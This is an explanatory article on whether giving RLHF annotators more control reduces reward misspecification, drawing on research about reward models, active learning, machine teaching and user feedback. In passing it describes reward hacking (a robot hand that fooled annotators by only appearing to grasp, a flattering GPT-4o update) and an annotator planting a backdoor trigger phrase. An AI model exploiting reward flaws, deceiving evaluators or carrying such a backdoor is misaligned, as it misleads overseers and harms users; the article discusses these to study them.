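# Does giving annotators more control reduce or increase reward misspecification?

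## What are annotator control and reward misspecification?

Many AI systems learn from a reward, a number that rates each piece of behaviour. For many tasks, such as writing a good summary or a tactful reply, nobody can write down a formula for that number, so developers collect people's judgments of example behaviour and fit a model that predicts them. The people who supply these judgments are called annotators, and they may be paid raters, domain experts or ordinary users. Reward misspecification occurs when the reward used in training differs from what people want in a way that changes which behaviour scores best. Annotator control is the say that annotators have over their own part of the process, such as which examples they judge and how they may answer. It isn't obvious that annotators with more control would convey their wishes better, partly because of how their judgments are turned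 into a reward.

### How judgments become a reward

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave it roughly its present form. The researchers showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. A typical answer took three to five seconds. With about 700 answers per task, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the true score. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task for which they had no scoring formula, using 900 comparisons made in under an hour.

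Language models go through much the same steps. An annotator sees a prompt with two responses, A and B, and picks one. A reward model, usually a language model with an extra output that emits a single number, gives each response a score r. The Bradley–Terry formula connects the scores to the choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If the scores are equal, the annotator has a 50% chance of picking A. The chance rises to 73% if A leads by one point and 95% if A leads by three. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction.

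The last step trains the policy, the model whose behaviour the developers care about. The policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Most developers also subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point. People see very little of this stage. In the 2017 experiments, they gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and the reward model scored the rest.

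RLHF is now one part of this kind of training. Lambert places it between fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks, such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Human judgment is left to cover the many tasks whose results a program cannot check.

### Four ways for the reward to go wrong

The intended reward is the scoring of behaviour that the relevant people would endorse if fully informed. Nobody observes it directly. People have only judgments, and problems arise when those judgments differ from the intended reward. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) sorts the known problems by the stage of training at which they appear. Sorting them by cause is more useful for thinking about annotators, because different causes need different remedies.

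Sometimes the judgments do not contain enough information to tell one reward from another. If the more accurate response in every pair is also the longer one, a reward for accuracy and a reward for length fit the data equally well, and more pairs of the same sort won't distinguish them. A bare choice also leaves out how much better the winner was. In an example from Casper and colleagues, annotators always value action A at 1. They recognise action B as worth 10 in 40% of cases, but overlook its merits in the other 60% and value it at 0. A wins most of the comparisons, even though the annotators' own valuations of B average 4.

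The learner can also misread sensible judgments. Every method needs a human model, an assumption about how a person's feedback depends on what the person wants. Under Bradley–Terry, people choose more reliably as the gap in scores widens, and nothing else about the situation matters. Christiano and colleagues thought this too generous, so they added a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, because people make mistakes even on easy pairs. The assumption can be much further off. *MAVRL* (2026), a paper on learning from several kinds of feedback at once, includes a stress test in which the learner treats extremely noisy labels as if they came from a nearly rational person.

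In other cases, the learner reads the annotators' judgments correctly, but the judgments are wrong. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people checking machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. They also describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The annotators saw only flat images, and the hand learned to move between the object and the viewer, which looked to them like grasping. Wrong judgments can't always be clearly separated from a wrong model of the human. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, proposes to model how well an annotator's answer is likely to match their real preferences, which in effect turns bad judgments into a modelling problem. This can work only to the extent that somebody knows where the annotators go wrong.

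Finally, training can carry the policy into behaviour that no annotator has judged. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all their feedback at the start of training instead of throughout. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The early comparisons weren't mistaken, but they came from a beginner's clumsy play and captured only part of what makes play good. This kind of error is awkward because training pushes the policy towards any behaviour that the reward model scores too highly.

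### Why small errors matter

Suppose a developer has dealt with all of this fairly well, and the learned score equals the true value of a response plus some independent error. The true value and the error each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The developer then draws 100 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, a method developers use in practice and call best-of-n sampling.

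The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.5. The score is the sum of two such quantities, the true value and the error, so its standard deviation is √2 and the winning score averages about 2.5 × 1.41, or 3.5. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the formula for the fraction of the winning score that is true value, Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error)). That fraction is one half here, so the winner is worth about 1.8 on average, and the rest of its score is error. Halving the error's standard deviation would shrink this gap but not remove it, since the winner would then score about 2.8 and be worth about 2.2.

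This is the mild version of the problem, because more selection still helps. The best of 10,000 responses scores about 5.4 and is worth about 2.7, so the true value has grown along with the gap. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, treats this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat (the law is roughly that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it). Anyone who knows how large the error is can discount the scores to match. This corrects the expected value but doesn't change which response is chosen, because halving every score leaves the same one on top.

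Because human labels are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimised against the smaller models. As optimisation continued, the gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed R = d(α − βd), where d measures how far the chosen responses have moved from the original policy's usual output, and α and β depend on factors such as the size of the reward model and the amount of data. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and beyond that point it falls as the learned score continues to rise.

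Gao and colleagues observe that independent normal error can't produce that fall. One possible explanation is that a few errors are enormous. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) construct a case in which such heavy-tailed errors lead to over-optimisation even though the true value has no extreme outliers. But *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) found that the scores of the reward models it examined were light-tailed, which points to the other possibility, that the error is not independent of the true value. Suppose the error averages zero at every level of quality but varies widely only among middling responses. Then nearly all of the highest scores belong to middling responses with large positive errors, and searching harder mostly finds more of them.

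A reward model's average error is a poor guide to what happens when a policy optimises against it. Fluri and colleagues show formally in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that low average error does not guarantee a good policy. Suppose a reward model is exactly right except on one response in 10,000, which it overrates by 10 points. Its average error is 0.001. Best-of-100 sampling would encounter the overrated response on about 1% of prompts, but a policy that learns to exploit the flaw can produce that response every time, making the average error on its own responses 10. This is reward hacking, where a policy scores well by exploiting a flaw in the reward. Lambert discusses a related failure in a product, the April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely flattering.

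Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still train a policy arbitrarily slowly. This happens when the responses the policy tends to produce get nearly equal scores, which leaves the algorithm with almost no signal to learn from. The right behaviour still scores best, so this isn't misspecification, but it does mean that feedback can fail for reasons unrelated to whether the annotators were right.

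### The five powers of an annotator

"Control" is a loose word for several different things. An annotator might have any of these powers without the others:

1. Choosing what is judged, for example by writing the prompt or deciding which reply deserves a comment.
2. Choosing the form of the response: a pick, a rating, a correction, a written explanation.
3. Setting the criteria, instead of applying somebody else's.
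4. Inspecting beyond what is shown, say by running the code or looking up the citation.
5. Seeing the effect of the feedback on the model, and revising it.

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and sorts human feedback along nine dimensions, several of which correspond to these powers. Its distinction between requested and volunteered feedback is especially useful. The developer knows how the system picked the items it requests judgments on, but not how people pick the items they volunteer judgments on. Volunteered feedback can therefore introduce selection bias, which is error that arises because the cases that receive feedback differ systematically from those that do not. It can also be informative, since what people choose to comment on reveals something about what they care about.

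Familiar arrangements hand out the powers quite unevenly.

| Arrangement | What is judged | Form of response | Criteria | Further inspection | Effect and revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater of fixed pairs | No | No | No | Seldom | No |
| Red-teamer | Yes | Seldom | In part | In part | In part |
| Expert writing a rubric | Seldom | In part | Yes | Often | Sometimes |
| User clicking thumbs-up | Yes | No | Yes, unstated | Yes | No |

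Annotators have the least control when they rate fixed pairs. The developer picks the pairs, and the criteria come from an instruction document that can cover many corner cases. Some interfaces appear to give raters more control than they do. Lambert describes early ones in which raters marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but developers reduced the answer to a binary choice before training, so the strength ratings could do little to improve or worsen the reward. Raters also don't usually see how their work was used. In Lambert's account, a typical contract delivers data in weekly batches over about six weeks while the developer watches for improvement in the model, but the arrangement doesn't require annotators to follow the results.

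A red-teamer is someone who talks to a model and tries to make it fail. Red-teamers choose the topic and the next message, so they largely decide what gets judged, and they can probe a suspicious answer with a follow-up question. They see the model's reply at once and can change their approach, but they don't see how the model behaves after it has trained on the conversation.

Experts who write rubrics (lists of explicit grading criteria) have a different kind of control. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that expert-written rubrics have been used as training rewards for models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, by Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), describes a smaller case at the investment firm Vanguard, where researchers trained a model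 to rewrite questions for a search system. Experts graded roughly 100 rewrites from 0 to 2 and explained each grade. The researchers distilled the explanations into four criteria, with weights that also came from the experts. They checked an AI judge against expert labels they had held back, then used it to apply the rubric during training. The experts therefore shaped the criteria and weights, while the researchers chose the sample.

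On one measure of retrieval, the result was up to 6% better than training on an all-or-nothing reward. This gain can't be credited to the experts' judgment alone. The combined reward also included an automatic measure of retrieval, and it gave different scores to competing rewrites in 44% of groups, against 6.5% for the all-or-nothing reward. Bansal and colleagues attribute much of the gain to these finer distinctions between rewrites, which Razin and colleagues showed that even an accurate reward can fail to make. The gain doesn't show whether the experts' criteria brought the reward closer to what they wanted.

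Users who click thumbs-up are an unusual case because they may have more kinds of control than the expert but can give feedback only through a single click, which doesn't record what they were reacting to. They write their own prompts, decide which replies to rate, apply whatever standard they like, and can try the answer to see whether it works. Metz and colleagues add that people who bother to click probably feel strongly, so an optional thumbs-up should not be interpreted the same way as an answer to a direct question.

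### Why more control might help, and why it might hurt

The argument for giving annotators more control is that a fixed comparison records little of what they know. An annotator may know that response A cites a court ruling that doesn't exist, that this mistake is common in the field, and that neither response is acceptable, but the click records only that B was better. With more control, the annotator might reduce several sources of error by supplying a pair that separates accuracy from length, checking the citation before judging, or objecting when the policy starts doing something new. Metz and colleagues argue on similar grounds for feedback much broader than comparisons. Some early evidence suggests that telling the learner more about what matters helps. In one of the 2017 robot tasks, human feedback worked better than artificial feedback computed from the official score, apparently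 because the researchers had asked annotators to prefer a robot that stood upright. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that criteria tailored to each prompt trained better models than a fixed generic list, which missed what particular prompts required. Both results suggest that plain comparisons miss useful information, but neither is a clean test of annotator control, since the researchers chose the criterion in the first case and language models wrote the criteria in the second.

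The case against more control is that the usual restrictions make feedback more consistent and harder to abuse. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons largely because people gave them far more consistently than scores. Even within the usual restrictions, Casper and colleagues report that rates of agreement among annotators, and between annotators and researchers, range from only 63% to 77%. If each annotator also picks the cases and the standard, the answers may come to reflect the person as much as the response. A single reward model has no good way to represent these differences, so it treats them as noise and favors the majority's preferences. Richer feedback also brings its own difficulties. Numerical ratings drift between annotators, corrections depend on the annotator's skill, and written comments need interpreting, which gives the human model more chances to be wrong. Some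 annotators may also abuse the freedom deliberately. Casper and colleagues point to a project that let annotators talk to the model about anything they liked. A malicious annotator could plant a trigger phrase in those conversations and prefer the harmful reply whenever it appeared, teaching the model to misbehave in response to the phrase. Nobody knows how practical this attack is against RLHF, but it would be much harder for an annotator who sees only pairs chosen by someone else.

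## What can annotators with more control tell the learner that fixed comparisons cannot?

A fixed comparison has only two possible answers, so ten of them can distinguish at most 2^10, or 1,024, candidate rewards, however much the annotator knows. Annotators who pick the cases themselves can exceed that limit, because their choice of cases also gives the learner information. How far they can exceed it depends on whether they know exactly what they want and whether they can tell what the learner is missing.

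### Three ways to learn one number

Suppose a chatbot has to learn how blunt its replies may be. Bluntness runs from 0 to 1, and the user finds every reply above some cut-off unacceptable. If the developer shows the user ten randomly chosen replies, the nearest acceptable one will be on average about 1/11 below the cut-off, and the nearest unacceptable one about 1/11 above it (unless the cut-off is close to 0 or 1). The learner then knows only that the cut-off is between these two replies, in an interval about 0.18 wide on average.

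In active learning, the learner chooses the queries. It can start at 0.5, move to 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, and halve the interval each time. Ten answers shrink the interval to 1/1,024, or about 0.001.

In machine teaching, a teacher picks examples with the learner in mind. A user who knows that the cut-off is 0.62 needs only two labels, one marking 0.6199 as acceptable and one marking 0.6201 as unacceptable. The learner then knows the cut-off to within an interval of 0.0002, which the user could shrink further by choosing closer examples. Each label is only a yes or no, so the precision comes entirely from where the user places them.

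*Mixed-Initiative Active Learning* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2011) points out that an active learner can never need fewer labels than the best possible teacher would, because a teacher who knew the answer could supply the same items the learner would query, with the same labels. The difference can be large. In their example, a concept depends on six yes-or-no features, each of which may be required, forbidden or irrelevant. Seven well-chosen examples are always enough to teach such a concept exactly. A learner that picks its own queries needs between 10 and 64, and a standard bound calls for 96 random examples just to be 95% sure of an error rate below 10%.

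### Teachers who leave gaps

The two-label lesson works only if the user knows the cut-off. Suppose the user guesses 0.62 but, when shown actual replies, would object to anything above 0.55. The labels at 0.6199 and 0.6201 then rule out the right answer, and the learner has no evidence that they are wrong. An active learner would instead query replies at 0.5, 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625 and so on, and the user would only have to react to each one. If people recognise rudeness more reliably than they can say where it begins, active learning is slower but gives the better result. Full control over the cases therefore relies more on people knowing their own preferences.

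People can also teach badly when they know the exact answer. Suh, Zhu and Amershi (2016), in *The Label Complexity of Mixed-Initiative Classifier Training*, tested the cut-off problem in an online experiment. Participants had to teach a robot assistant which car prices between $10,000 and $30,000 were acceptable, and were told that the limit was $19,000. Labelling $19,000 and $19,001 was enough to teach this limit, whereas a learner choosing its own queries needed 14 labels. Of the 38 people with full control, 12 gave exactly those two labels, 11 gave more than necessary, and 15 stopped before their labels identified the limit. In a harder version with both a lower and an upper limit, 22 of 37 stopped too early. These incomplete lessons contained only correct labels, because the researchers had excluded everyone who mislabelled an item.

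These teachers did not understand the learner well. One participant added a price below $19,000 to show the robot that the price could go down, which the robot already assumed. Others thought the robot needed a typical example from the middle of the range. People taught more efficiently after seeing worked examples of efficient lessons, and explaining step by step why the lessons worked helped more.

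A simpler fix was to divide the control. The person could supply the first two labels, and the learner then took over and asked questions until it had the answer. Everyone finished, using an average of 6.6 labels instead of 14. Suh and colleagues also prove that, even if the person's own examples are useless, this arrangement takes at most twice as many labels as the learner would have needed alone.

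### Teaching a robot with and without its questions

In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) ran a similar comparison face to face. Twenty-four people each taught four concepts to Simon, a humanoid robot, across a table that held 24 paper shapes of different colours and sizes. The person made an object by placing one shape above another, and 552 objects were possible. Each concept fixed three of an object's six features. A "house", for example, was a pink triangle of any size above a square of any size or colour. The person could tell Simon that the object was a house, tell it that the object wasn't, or test it by asking for a guess. Each session ended when the person thought Simon had learned the concept or had stopped making progress.

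The sessions differed in when Simon asked questions. Each question requested a specific swap, such as a large pink circle in place of the bottom piece, to create the example Simon had selected next. Simon never asked in one session, asked after every label in another, and in a third asked only after unhelpful examples or when few useful ones remained. In the last session, it asked only when the person said, "do you have any questions?" People could ignore the requests.

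| When Simon asked | Accuracy (F1) | People who taught the exact concept | Teachers' own estimate of accuracy | Who had control (1 = person, 7 = robot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 77.8% | 6 of 24 | 88.1% | 2.50 |
| After every label | 100% | 24 of 24 | 95.3% | 4.46 |
| Under set conditions | 98.6% | 23 of 24 | 94.3% | 3.25 |
| On request | 97.5% | 20 of 24 | 91.4% | 3.25 |

These figures come from *Guided Teaching Interactions with Robots* (Cakmak, 2012), a thesis that covers the same experiment. The F1 score is high only if the robot accepts most true members of the concept and rejects most other objects.

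People did worst when they had the most control. They knew the concept exactly, but their examples didn't cover enough cases. If every house that someone shows Simon has a green base, Simon can't tell whether green matters. The same ambiguity arises in RLHF when the more accurate response is always the longer one. Simon's questions were about exactly these ambiguous features. Teachers in the no-question session also overestimated Simon's accuracy by ten points, even though they could test it whenever they liked. Presumably they tested the cases that came to mind, which would have been much like the ones they had already taught and so would have revealed few of Simon's mistakes.

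Constant questions had drawbacks, though smaller ones than later accounts suggest. Some participants complained that the questions were annoying, that they "lost track of what I was trying to teach", and that the session "turned my brain off". *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes this as a decline in people's mental model of the robot, Simon, but the evidence for a decline consists of these remarks, and the ratings don't support it. On a seven-point scale, people rated their picture of what Simon knew at 5.08 under constant questions and 4.08 under none, and their estimates of its accuracy were also closer to the truth under constant questions.

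The experiment's no-question session always came first, so some of the later improvement may be due to practice. Each arrangement also had its own concept, which may have been easier or harder to teach than the others. Practice alone seems unlikely to have taken people from 6 exact lessons out of 24 to between 20 and 24, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

Even so, the results count against leaving the choice of cases entirely to annotators. They give much more support to letting annotators lead and call for help. When Simon asked questions only on request, people controlled the timing and could refuse any suggestion, and Cakmak and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between this and constant questioning. People also enjoyed this session most, and two thirds preferred it to the one in which Simon decided when to ask. An equivalent for language models might let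 annotators write their own prompts and show them, on request, pairs of responses that the reward model can't rank.

### Errors that the learner would never ask about

Learner-chosen queries tend to miss errors that the learner is confident about. Simon picked examples on which its remaining hypotheses disagreed, and active learners commonly pick the cases they are most uncertain about. Random sampling is also unlikely to find these errors when they are rare. If a reward model badly overrates one response in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 pairs has only an 18% chance of including such a response.

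The price-range task shows how much a person can help when the important cases are rare. The acceptable range ran from $1,260 to $1,360 on a scale from $500 to $1,500, and the learner needed 26 queries to identify it. It used 14 of them to find one acceptable price, because halving an interval only helps once the interval is known to contain an edge of the range. For a range that covers a fraction w of the scale, this first search can take up to about 2/w queries, or 200 if the range covers 1%. A person who can name one acceptable price ends the search at once, and doesn't need to teach well in any other way because the learner can find the edges by itself.

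In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost asked online workers to find cases that a classifier would get wrong. They paid workers more when the classifier was further off, which gave them a reason to look for confident errors. The workers found more errors than standard methods did, and many more confident ones. The errors also tended to fall into coherent areas that the classifier had missed entirely, which makes them more informative than isolated errors.

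These results suggest a division of labour. The learner can track which combinations nobody has covered, a task people do poorly even with 552 objects, and people can use outside knowledge to find cases that the learner wrongly treats as settled. But people who hunt for errors produce a lopsided sample, and controlled trials are needed to test whether training on it improves a model.

### Saying more than "this one is better"

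The annotators discussed so far chose cases but answered with simple labels. People want to say much more when given the chance, and sometimes they do so even when the interface doesn't allow it.

Amershi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal had people train a simulated robot to bake a cake. People gave rewards and penalties by dragging the mouse, with longer drags for larger amounts, and could attach the feedback to a particular object. They were told that they couldn't instruct the robot which action to take, but they tried to anyway by rewarding objects they wanted it to use next, such as an empty bowl that it could pick up. The algorithm treated every reward as feedback on what the robot had already done. When Thomaz and Breazeal changed the interface and the algorithm to allow for guidance, the robot learned significantly better.

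Restricting people to one way of giving feedback did not make that feedback any cleaner, because they used it to express both approval and advice. A separate way to give advice probably helped both by adding information and by making the rewards' meaning more consistent. Mistaking advice for approval can do lasting damage when nobody notices it.

Amershi and colleagues also describe a study by Kaochar and colleagues (2011), in which people taught a simulated drone to carry out missions. They could demonstrate the right behaviour, give examples of a concept or give feedback on what the drone did, and could switch between these methods at any time. Nobody taught by feedback alone, and people generally used it after the other methods. Standard RLHF follows a similar order, since developers usually fine-tune a model on example answers before collecting comparisons. But the annotators who make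 the comparisons can't go back and demonstrate when a comparison doesn't convey what they mean.

Simone Stumpf and colleagues (2007) removed almost all the restrictions on feedback. They showed people paper mock-ups of a program that sorted email, with explanations of its decisions, and asked for any feedback that might correct its mistakes. They used paper so that people wouldn't take the program for a finished product and hold back. The participants produced about 500 pieces of feedback. Many went well beyond correcting a label, for instance by suggesting which words the program should use and how much weight to give them.

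Comments about features can settle questions that labels leave open. For example, if the accurate response is always the longer one, an annotator can write that length doesn't matter. Cakmak makes the same point about the robot Simon, which can ask whether the colour of the top piece matters for a house instead of needing several examples to find out. Georgia Tech reported that in a related study of robot learners, 72% of participants rated questions about features as the smartest kind, though this is weak evidence of how reliable people's answers would be.

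Getting the comment into the model is difficult. An email filter that counts words can lower the weight of a word, but a reward model built on a large language model has no single setting for length, so somebody has to translate the comment into training data. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) describes one strategy, which is to generate new examples that reflect the correction and retrain on them. For length, these could be pairs in which the shorter answer is the accurate one.

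Edits avoid some of this translation. Suppose an annotator replaces an invented court ruling with a real one and leaves the rest of the answer alone. The old and new versions then differ almost only in the ruling, so tone, structure and length can't explain the preference. A developer sampling pairs at random would rarely find one so informative. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Ge Gao and colleagues (2024) used a language model to turn a user's past edits into a written description of what the user wanted, and added it to later prompts. In tests on summaries and emails, this left users with less editing to do than the alternatives did, although a language model simulated the users.

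The parts that an annotator leaves alone are harder to interpret. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026) reviews a field in which people correct a program's outlines of objects in images. Someone who completes and corrects a whole outline has judged all of it, but if they only mark a few mistakes, the status of the rest is unknown. An untouched paragraph in an edited answer is similarly ambiguous because the annotator may have approved it, skimmed it or run out of time.

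### What a fuller answer costs

Counting labels understates how long teaching takes. In the price-range task of Suh and colleagues, people labelled 17.3 items a minute when the computer chose them and 2.8 when they thought of the items themselves. Both groups spent about a minute on the task, so using fewer labels didn't save time. People mislabelled 2.2% of the items they entered themselves, compared with 4% of the items the computer chose. Suh and colleagues suspect that people paid less attention to the computer's choices. Another possibility is that the computer chose many prices near a boundary, which are easy to get wrong.

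Asking annotators for more detail can also change which problems they report. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The figures were labelled as coming from an AI system, but the researchers had planted the errors by hand. Half the participants only had to mark wrong figures as incorrect, while the others also had to supply the right values. Those who had to supply corrections flagged fewer figures, so they missed more real errors but raised fewer false alarms. Overall accuracy was 68% with the extra step and 66% without it, a difference that disappeared once the researchers adjusted for who the participants were and how long they took.

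For a reward model, missed errors and false alarms probably don't cancel out. A missed error marks a faulty output as good, and training then pushes the policy towards more of the same. A false alarm makes the policy avoid something harmless, which is a loss but doesn't give it a flaw to exploit. If that is right, annotators should be able to flag a problem without having to fix it. The experiment tested a requirement to fix problems, so it provides little evidence about what would happen if people could choose between flagging and fixing. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference.

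Beck and colleagues also found a limit unrelated to effort. Participants caught 82% of errors involving mistyped digits but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules, even though the rules appeared on every screen. A freer form of response doesn't help annotators correct errors they haven't recognised.

The fairest way to test a richer type of response is to give annotators the same amount of time as they get with a simpler one. Sporring found such a test of RootPainter, a program that learns to outline structures in images. Two annotators worked on three datasets, either correcting the program's mistakes as it learned or labelling images in full. Measurements from the resulting models matched the reference values slightly better after corrections, with an R² of 0.80 against 0.75 (1 would be a perfect match), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. With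 only two annotators, the test could easily have missed a real advantage. Corrections showed a larger benefit in a study of Cellpose, a program for outlining cells. One annotator who corrected its output while it retrained had to draw 167 cells by hand instead of 663 for one type of image, and 158 instead of 897 for another. Some of that reduction may have come from starting with a pretrained model, and Sporring notes that the number of cells drawn doesn't measure working time.

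Correcting a model in detail may also change how annotators judge it. Honeycutt and colleagues showed 107 people the output of a simulated face detector whose accuracy stayed at 80%. Some only said whether each result was correct, while others also redrew the boxes around the faces. Those who redrew the boxes were more inclined to think that the detector had got worse, whether or not they had been told that it was learning from their feedback. The researchers suggest that fixing an error makes it more memorable. When they repeated the study with a program that classified textbook passages, where people adjusted the list of words that mattered most, this difference disappeared, and participants in all groups tended to think that the program was improving when it wasn't. Annotators who decide when to stop or what to revise therefore need a better guide than their impression of the model's performance.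 One option is to score the model on cases they haven't taught it.

### Feedback that users volunteer

Chatbot users often correct the chatbot's answers, at no cost to the developer. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 real conversations turn by turn and found that more than half of the messages in later turns contained feedback on the previous answer. Most of it was negative. Users rephrased the request, pointed out a mistake, explained how to fix it or asked for something that was missing. These messages give much more information than a thumbs-down, so they ought to make good training material.

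To test this, Liu and colleagues collected answers that had drawn complaints and had a stronger model rewrite them. They gave the model only the user's original request in one version and added the complaint in the other. They then trained two small language models on the rewritten answers. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, including the complaint improved scores in three of four comparisons and made no difference in the fourth. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, it lowered scores in all four, in the worst case from 51.7 to 31.8. One explanation they offer is that WildBench requests state explicitly what the user wants, while training on complaints encourages a model to look for wishes that the user hasn't stated.

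Praise was also a problem. Prompts that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average, and when the researchers read them, they found users praising the model for complying with requests it should have refused. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would reward some of that compliance.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that user feedback is useful but that the usual way of scoring it hides this. They asked models to revise answers that real users had complained about, with and without showing them the complaint. A large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases when it saw the complaint and 70% when it didn't. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%. Yet when an AI judge compared the two revisions, it tended to prefer the one written without the complaint. Even in cases where the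 model fixed the problem only when it saw the complaint, the judge picked the fixed answer 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

These figures depend on a second AI judge, which decided whether each revision had dealt with the complaint. The judge agreed well with human checkers on artificial errors with known answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). On real conversations, kappa was only 0.24, so the results on artificial errors are firmer evidence. Feedback on the artificial errors raised the rate of successful fixes from 86% to 96% for the large model and from 43% to 78% for the small one. However, the model that planted each error also wrote the feedback on it, in place of a real user.

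The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured whether a complaint helps a model repair the answer that prompted it, while Liu and colleagues measured whether training on many such repairs improves answers to other people's questions. A complaint can easily help repair one answer without improving the others. For example, when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it isn't vegan, the complaint shows what that person wants but is misleading about what other users want. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model screen out such feedback before their tests, and it classified only 47.9% of the complaints as ones that should apply to every user who asked the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its decisions. A developer who trained a single reward on all the feedback without this screening would teach it many preferences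 that are each specific to one person.

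## What goes wrong when the learner misreads an annotator's choices?

The complaint that a pasta recipe wasn't vegan was perfectly good feedback. It became misleading only if the learner took it to be what everyone wants. Any choice an annotator makes carries the same risk, because a learner has to infer what the choice says about the person's wishes. After seeing a choice c, it updates its belief in each candidate reward θ by Bayes' rule:

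P(θ | c) ∝ P(c | θ) × P(θ)

P(θ) is the learner's belief about θ before it sees the choice. P(c | θ) is the human model, the probability that someone who wanted θ would choose c. If the human model is wrong, even an honest and well-informed choice can make the learner's belief less accurate. Annotators with more control make more kinds of choice, and the human model has to cover all of them.

### Grass or pavement

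Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, imagine a robot that watches someone walk to a destination and tries to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. The robot knows that the pavement is always allowed. Suppose it initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to grass being allowed. Someone who is simply walking takes either surface with equal probability if grass is allowed, and keeps to the pavement if it isn't. Someone who is trying to teach the robot always takes the grass when it is allowed, because that is the only way to show the robot that it is.

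The person takes the pavement. A learner that expects ordinary walking gives "grass is allowed" a probability of

(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3.

A learner that expects teaching gives it 0, since a teacher would have used the grass.

Each learner correctly interprets the kind of person it assumes, but the two make different mistakes with the other kind. When a teacher takes the pavement, the learner that assumes ordinary walking correctly leans towards grass being forbidden, but is less confident than it could be. The learner that assumes teaching makes a worse mistake when an ordinary walker happens to take the pavement although grass is allowed, because it becomes certain that grass is forbidden. The table shows the error for each pairing, measured as the squared difference between the learner's probability that grass is allowed and the truth (1 if it is, 0 if not), averaged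 over both cases.

| Person | What the learner expects | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Teaching | 0 |
| Teaching | Ordinary behaviour | 0.06 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary behaviour | 0.17 |
| Ordinary | Teaching | 0.25 |

Milli and Dragan prove that this order holds for any task in which the person and the learner share the same payoff. Call the ordinary person H0 and the teacher H1. R0 is the learner that responds best to H0, and R1 is the learner that responds best to H1. U(H, R) is the payoff that a pair achieves together. The proof has three steps:

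1. U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0), because R1 is the best response to H1.
2. U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0), because H1 is a person who has changed their behaviour in a way that helps R0, or at least does no harm.
3. U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1), because R0 is the best response to H0.

Together these give U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1).

This means an annotator who teaches does no worse than one who doesn't, provided the learner reads both literally, as if they were behaving ordinarily. The worst result comes when the learner looks for lessons in choices that weren't meant to teach. Steps 1 and 3 follow from how the proof defines the learners, but step 2 assumes something about people. They don't have to teach well, but their teaching must improve on their ordinary behavior for a learner that reads it literally.

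### Does teaching help a literal learner?

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on data from an earlier experiment led by Mark Ho. Sixty people moved through grids with a goal worth 10 points and tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty for stepping on it, which makes eight possible rewards. In half the conditions, people were paid only for their own points. In the other half, they were also paid for the points a second person scored after watching their route. People with an audience tended to visit several safe colours and sometimes looped over safe tiles to show that they were safe. The learner had to identify the right reward from each route.

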